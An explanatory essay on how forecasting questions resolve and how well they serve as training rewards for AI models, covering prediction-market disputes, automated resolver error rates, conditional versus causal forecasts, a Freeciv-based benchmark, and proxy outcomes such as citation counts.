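A court's published decision is the definitive record of how the court ruled, so a forecast of the ruling can be scored without measurement error. A model rewarded for such forecasts learns to predict what judges will decide. That is useful to someone deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, but it doesn't teach the model which side has the better legal argument.

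The drug trial is the only task in the table whose outcome includes a comparison with a different choice. Start-up and career advice usually produce one result for one person, and the rejected option, such as the shop the café owner didn't lease, has no outcome to compare it with.

A single piece of advice often combines several of these tasks. An adviser might tell a founder that a regulator will approve the product by June, so the founder should hire a sales team now. The forecast about approval resolves in June, so a trainer can reward it with a proper score, but the hiring recommendation needs some other kind of reward.

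### How factual questions fail to resolve

Even a question about a public event can end without a clear answer. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, there was about $57 million of trading on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform", according to the law firm Steptoe's *It's Not On The House* (2026). She appeared briefly in the background of the half-time show, without a microphone. In June, traders in a market on peace with Iran disputed whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

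More precise wording helps only if the writer foresees what will happen. One Polymarket contract covered whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last six days of May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. The dispute was over whether the sale, which nobody doubted, had to be public before the deadline to count.

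Polymarket then announced that later confirmation didn't count. A student who had bet on "yes" after the disclosure lost $35,000, according to Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero*. Prediction markets call such announcements "clarifications" and issue them while people are still trading. A model that had correctly forecast the sale would have received a poor score because of a condition added after its forecast. Trainers can avoid this by saving the wording from the forecast date and dropping any question whose meaning later changed.

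Sometimes the list of possible answers doesn't fit the result. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. The organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market could mark only one answer correct.

Events can also be cancelled, or their results may never appear, as happened to many of *FutureWorld*'s daily questions. Late resolution is also a problem for backtests. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer after the event, and others then have time to challenge it. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) therefore dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule, which prevents the kind of leak that affected the Monaco Grand Prix question.

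These problems are hard to spot from the wording alone. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave language models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model classified 57% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports, but the models may instead be bad at noticing ambiguity. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* argues that its superforecasters would still ask for many clarifications of questions written by language models.

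### How often resolvers make mistakes

The most useful measurements for trainers come from a system that both writes and resolves questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Language-model agents with web access used them to write 14,073 questions. Other agents then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it later. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

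In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 then also answered. Bosse and colleagues then paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each.

The expert found four mistakes. Two were wrong "yes" or "no" answers, and two were answers to questions that should have had none. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

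Three of the 100 questions had no valid answer and had to be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the necessary figures. The estimated annulment rate for the machine-written questions is 3.9%, with an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. The rate for questions written by people on Metaculus is about 8%, so this sample doesn't establish that machine-written questions are annulled less often. In a separate review, expert forecasters rated 12 of 149 questions (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

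Agreement between resolvers is weak evidence that a question has an answer. On their own, the three Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's criteria allowed those sources.

The agents also struggled to establish that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list in the last weeks of 2025. The reliable way to check is to search the official database, which many agents can't operate. The Gemini agents got the answer wrong because they relied on web searches, which may miss an obscure addition.

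This kind of mistake doesn't average out. If a resolver usually answers "no" when it finds no news, a forecaster trained on its answers will learn to give low probabilities to events that journalists ignore. This can happen even if the forecaster has no influence on the resolver.

Weaker resolvers make many more mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested three small or older models on 1,189 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. All three received the same search results, which excluded anything published more than a day after the resolution date. The models answered separately, and their combined answers were 83.43% accurate, compared with 59% for always answering "no".

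When the models could discuss their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions and were right on 97.87% of those, so their accuracy on the rest was about 71%. A trainer could use the confident answers and send the others to people, but discarding the others would leave a training set of easy cases. In Kota's results, accuracy was above 92% for sports and below 67% for questions about companies.

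Figures for disputed markets are much lower, but they count different things:

- Wen and colleagues found 558 disputes among 140,582 Polymarket events by October 2025, or about 0.4%.
- Kota puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5% on UMA, the service that settles Polymarket's contested questions. One market can have several proposals.
- Polymarket says that 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*.

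Disputes are increasing as the market grows. The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in the first five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

UMA's votes are an imperfect way to resolve disputes. Anyone who holds its digital tokens can vote, and larger holdings carry more weight. A Wall Street Journal analysis, republished by Mint, found that at least one voter had money at stake in nearly one in five disputes over the past year. Voters also lose money if they are in the minority. UMA intends this penalty to encourage correct votes, but it has the same weakness as other rewards for agreement.

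### Conditional and causal questions

A trainer can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, and even a perfectly accurate one may be bad advice. The forecast gives the conditional probability $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of $Y$ in cases where $X$ happens. Someone deciding whether to do $X$ needs the causal probability $P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(X))$, the chance of $Y$ if somebody makes $X$ happen regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to it.

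Suppose strong and weak economies are equally common, and café owners mostly expand in strong ones:

| | Strong economy | Weak economy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of owners who lease a second shop | 80% | 20% |
| Survival with a second shop | 70% | 30% |
| Survival without one | 80% | 40% |

In either economy, opening a second shop lowers the chance of survival by ten points. But 80% of the owners who expand do so in a strong economy, so their overall survival rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, compared with 48% for owners who don't expand. A proper score rewards a model for answering 62% and 48%, because those are the correct conditional forecasts. An owner who took these forecasts as advice would expand and make his business less likely to survive.

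FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a real example. The company asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage, depending on whether the United States passed a law by the end of 2026 to pause the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model estimated 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and its reasoning was that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock, which could also cause the damage. The higher estimate didn't mean that the law itself would cause a disaster.

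One way to obtain a causal forecast is to ask for separate conditional forecasts in different circumstances and average them:

$$P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c).$$

In the café example, $c$ is the state of the economy, and the formula gives 50% with the second shop and 60% without it. The formula works only if $c$ includes everything that affects both the choice and the result. Astral Codex Ten notes that ten yes-or-no circumstances would require 1,024 combinations, too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

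FutureSearch takes a simpler approach, telling its forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide and to forecast the result of each option. The company recommends this only when one person decides, supplies the relevant background, will act soon and can't easily reverse the decision. These conditions make sense, because an adviser who already knows the state of the economy and the owner's reasons for expanding learns little more about the café's prospects from seeing him sign the lease. But FutureSearch cites a track record only for ordinary forecasts and gives no accuracy measurements for its causal ones.

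We can't measure what would have happened if we had made a single decision differently. Randomising the choice across many similar decisions can only show which option works better on average.

### Replaying history in Freeciv

The Forecasting Research Institute makes conditional forecasts of the effects of policies, so it needs to know whether they can be trusted. It found that AI systems did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the systems seemed not to fully understand conditions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's experts expect this to improve gradually as models get better, and are preparing a new test.

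To score causal questions as well, the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from the same position. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) turns the game into a forecasting benchmark. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts events between turns 90 and 270, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities. The program then shows how the game continued.

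In two pilot experiments, the researchers either changed a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. Nine models made forecasts with and without being told of the change. For every model, the forecasts that took the change into account were closer on average to what happened in the changed game.

This is encouraging but limited evidence of causal reasoning. Some questions were about the size of a civilization's treasury, and a model can add 500 to a treasury without understanding how money affects a war. A separate check with Claude Opus 4.5 was also mixed. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question contained a condition that changed nothing, but it worsened to 0.360 with the change to a republic. Lee, Merrill and Karger take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". However,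 its forecasts with that change were less accurate than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

Comparing one continuation with another also mixes the effect of the change with luck. A civilization might have 27 cities as a republic and 24 otherwise because it won a battle by chance. Lee, Merrill and Karger propose running each position many times and scoring forecasts against the share of runs in which the event occurred. If a civilization passes 25 cities in 60 of 100 runs as a republic and in 45 of 100 otherwise, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about seven. Even with perfect replays, a trainer would need hundreds of runs to measure a modest effect well.

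The game is hard to forecast even without interventions. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, the latter slightly worse than always answering 50%. In a small trial, ten people's combined forecasts did no better than giving every possible answer the same probability.

Nobody knows how well results from Freeciv carry over to the real world. Across 30 models, the ranking on the game's yes-or-no questions had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking on real questions in ForecastBench, so a model's rank on one test only partly predicts its rank on the other. The computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas people can respond to a policy in new ways. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark based on Freeciv, warns that good scores don't validate policy recommendations for human societies. Astral Codex Ten defends a narrower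 use of the game, on the grounds that the gap between a model's ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in both settings even if real events are harder to forecast.

### Does a question that resolves have a right answer?

A question can have a right answer even if nobody can find it, and resolving a question doesn't always settle what people wanted to know.

A question that has a true answer may still fail to resolve because the event left no trace. For example, a certain number of people were waiting at a particular tram stop at eight o'clock on 3 March 1911, but if nobody counted them, no resolver will ever find that number.

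It is less clear whether questions about what would have happened have answers. In Freeciv, a researcher can find out how a game would have gone by replaying it from a saved position, and the answer doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone does. But if 60 of 100 replays end in success, "Would it have succeeded?" may have no yes-or-no answer, only a 60% chance of success. The same may be true of the shop the café rejected, though that decision can't be replayed.

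Conversely, a procedure can produce an answer where there was no fact to find. In 2025, people traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders considered a suit and others didn't. UMA's voters chose "no". Their decision settled who got paid, but if "suit" has no sharp boundary, they weren't discovering whether he had worn one.

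A model can still learn to predict such decisions. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed markets, giving them web access to information from before UMA's final vote. The best model agreed with the final decision in 89.58% of them. This suggests that most decisions follow from public evidence, though the models may also have found discussions of how people were likely to vote, and agreement doesn't show that the decisions were correct.

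When a question resolves, a stated procedure has produced an answer that the forecaster didn't choose, which is enough to compute a reward. But the answer may not reflect anything beyond the procedure, and agreement between different procedures is better evidence that it does than resolution is. For example, thermometers of different designs in the same place give nearly the same reading, and the best explanation is that they all measure the temperature. If citations, successful replications and expert reviews all favoured the same papers, that would be some evidence that they track a common quality, though they might all be tracking the authors' fame.

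### What changes when a trainer chooses a stand-in

A trainer who can't score a paper's merit can ask instead whether it will have 100 citations within five years. That question will have a clear answer, but a paper's citation count may not reflect its merit. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas attracted little attention until 1900, so a correct forecast of its early citations would have been low. A seriously flawed paper can also collect many citations from its critics.

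This does little harm if the user wants a forecast of citations and knows that the model is giving one. Rewarding advice by the same outcome is more harmful. Suppose one research direction has a 50% chance of producing a well-cited paper and a 1% chance of solving an important problem, while a neglected direction has a 5% chance of producing a well-cited paper and a 10% chance of solving the problem. A citation reward favours recommending the first direction, even to a researcher who cares only about solving the problem.

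Official decisions can be stand-ins too. Bosse and colleagues include a question about whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve the drug reproxalap for dry eye disease by the end of 2025. Approval depends partly on whether the drug works, but also on the quality of the application and the agency's timetable. The deadline also changes the task. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved "no". A model trained on such questions learns that institutions are slow, but learns little about whether they eventually carry out their plans.

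Filtering for questions that are easy to resolve also changes what the model practises. Bosse and colleagues kept a question only if a checking agent was very certain that another agent could resolve it. This makes the rewards more reliable, but it favours questions about events that leave a clear public record over questions like whether a person will be glad they changed careers.

Scoring advice can require a value judgment even when every relevant outcome is known. An AI career adviser could learn to forecast the pay and free time that two jobs would bring. But if one job pays €10,000 more a year and the other leaves ten more free hours a week, even perfectly accurate forecasts don't show which is better. To reward a recommendation, the trainer has to decide how much an hour of free time is worth, which differs from person to person.
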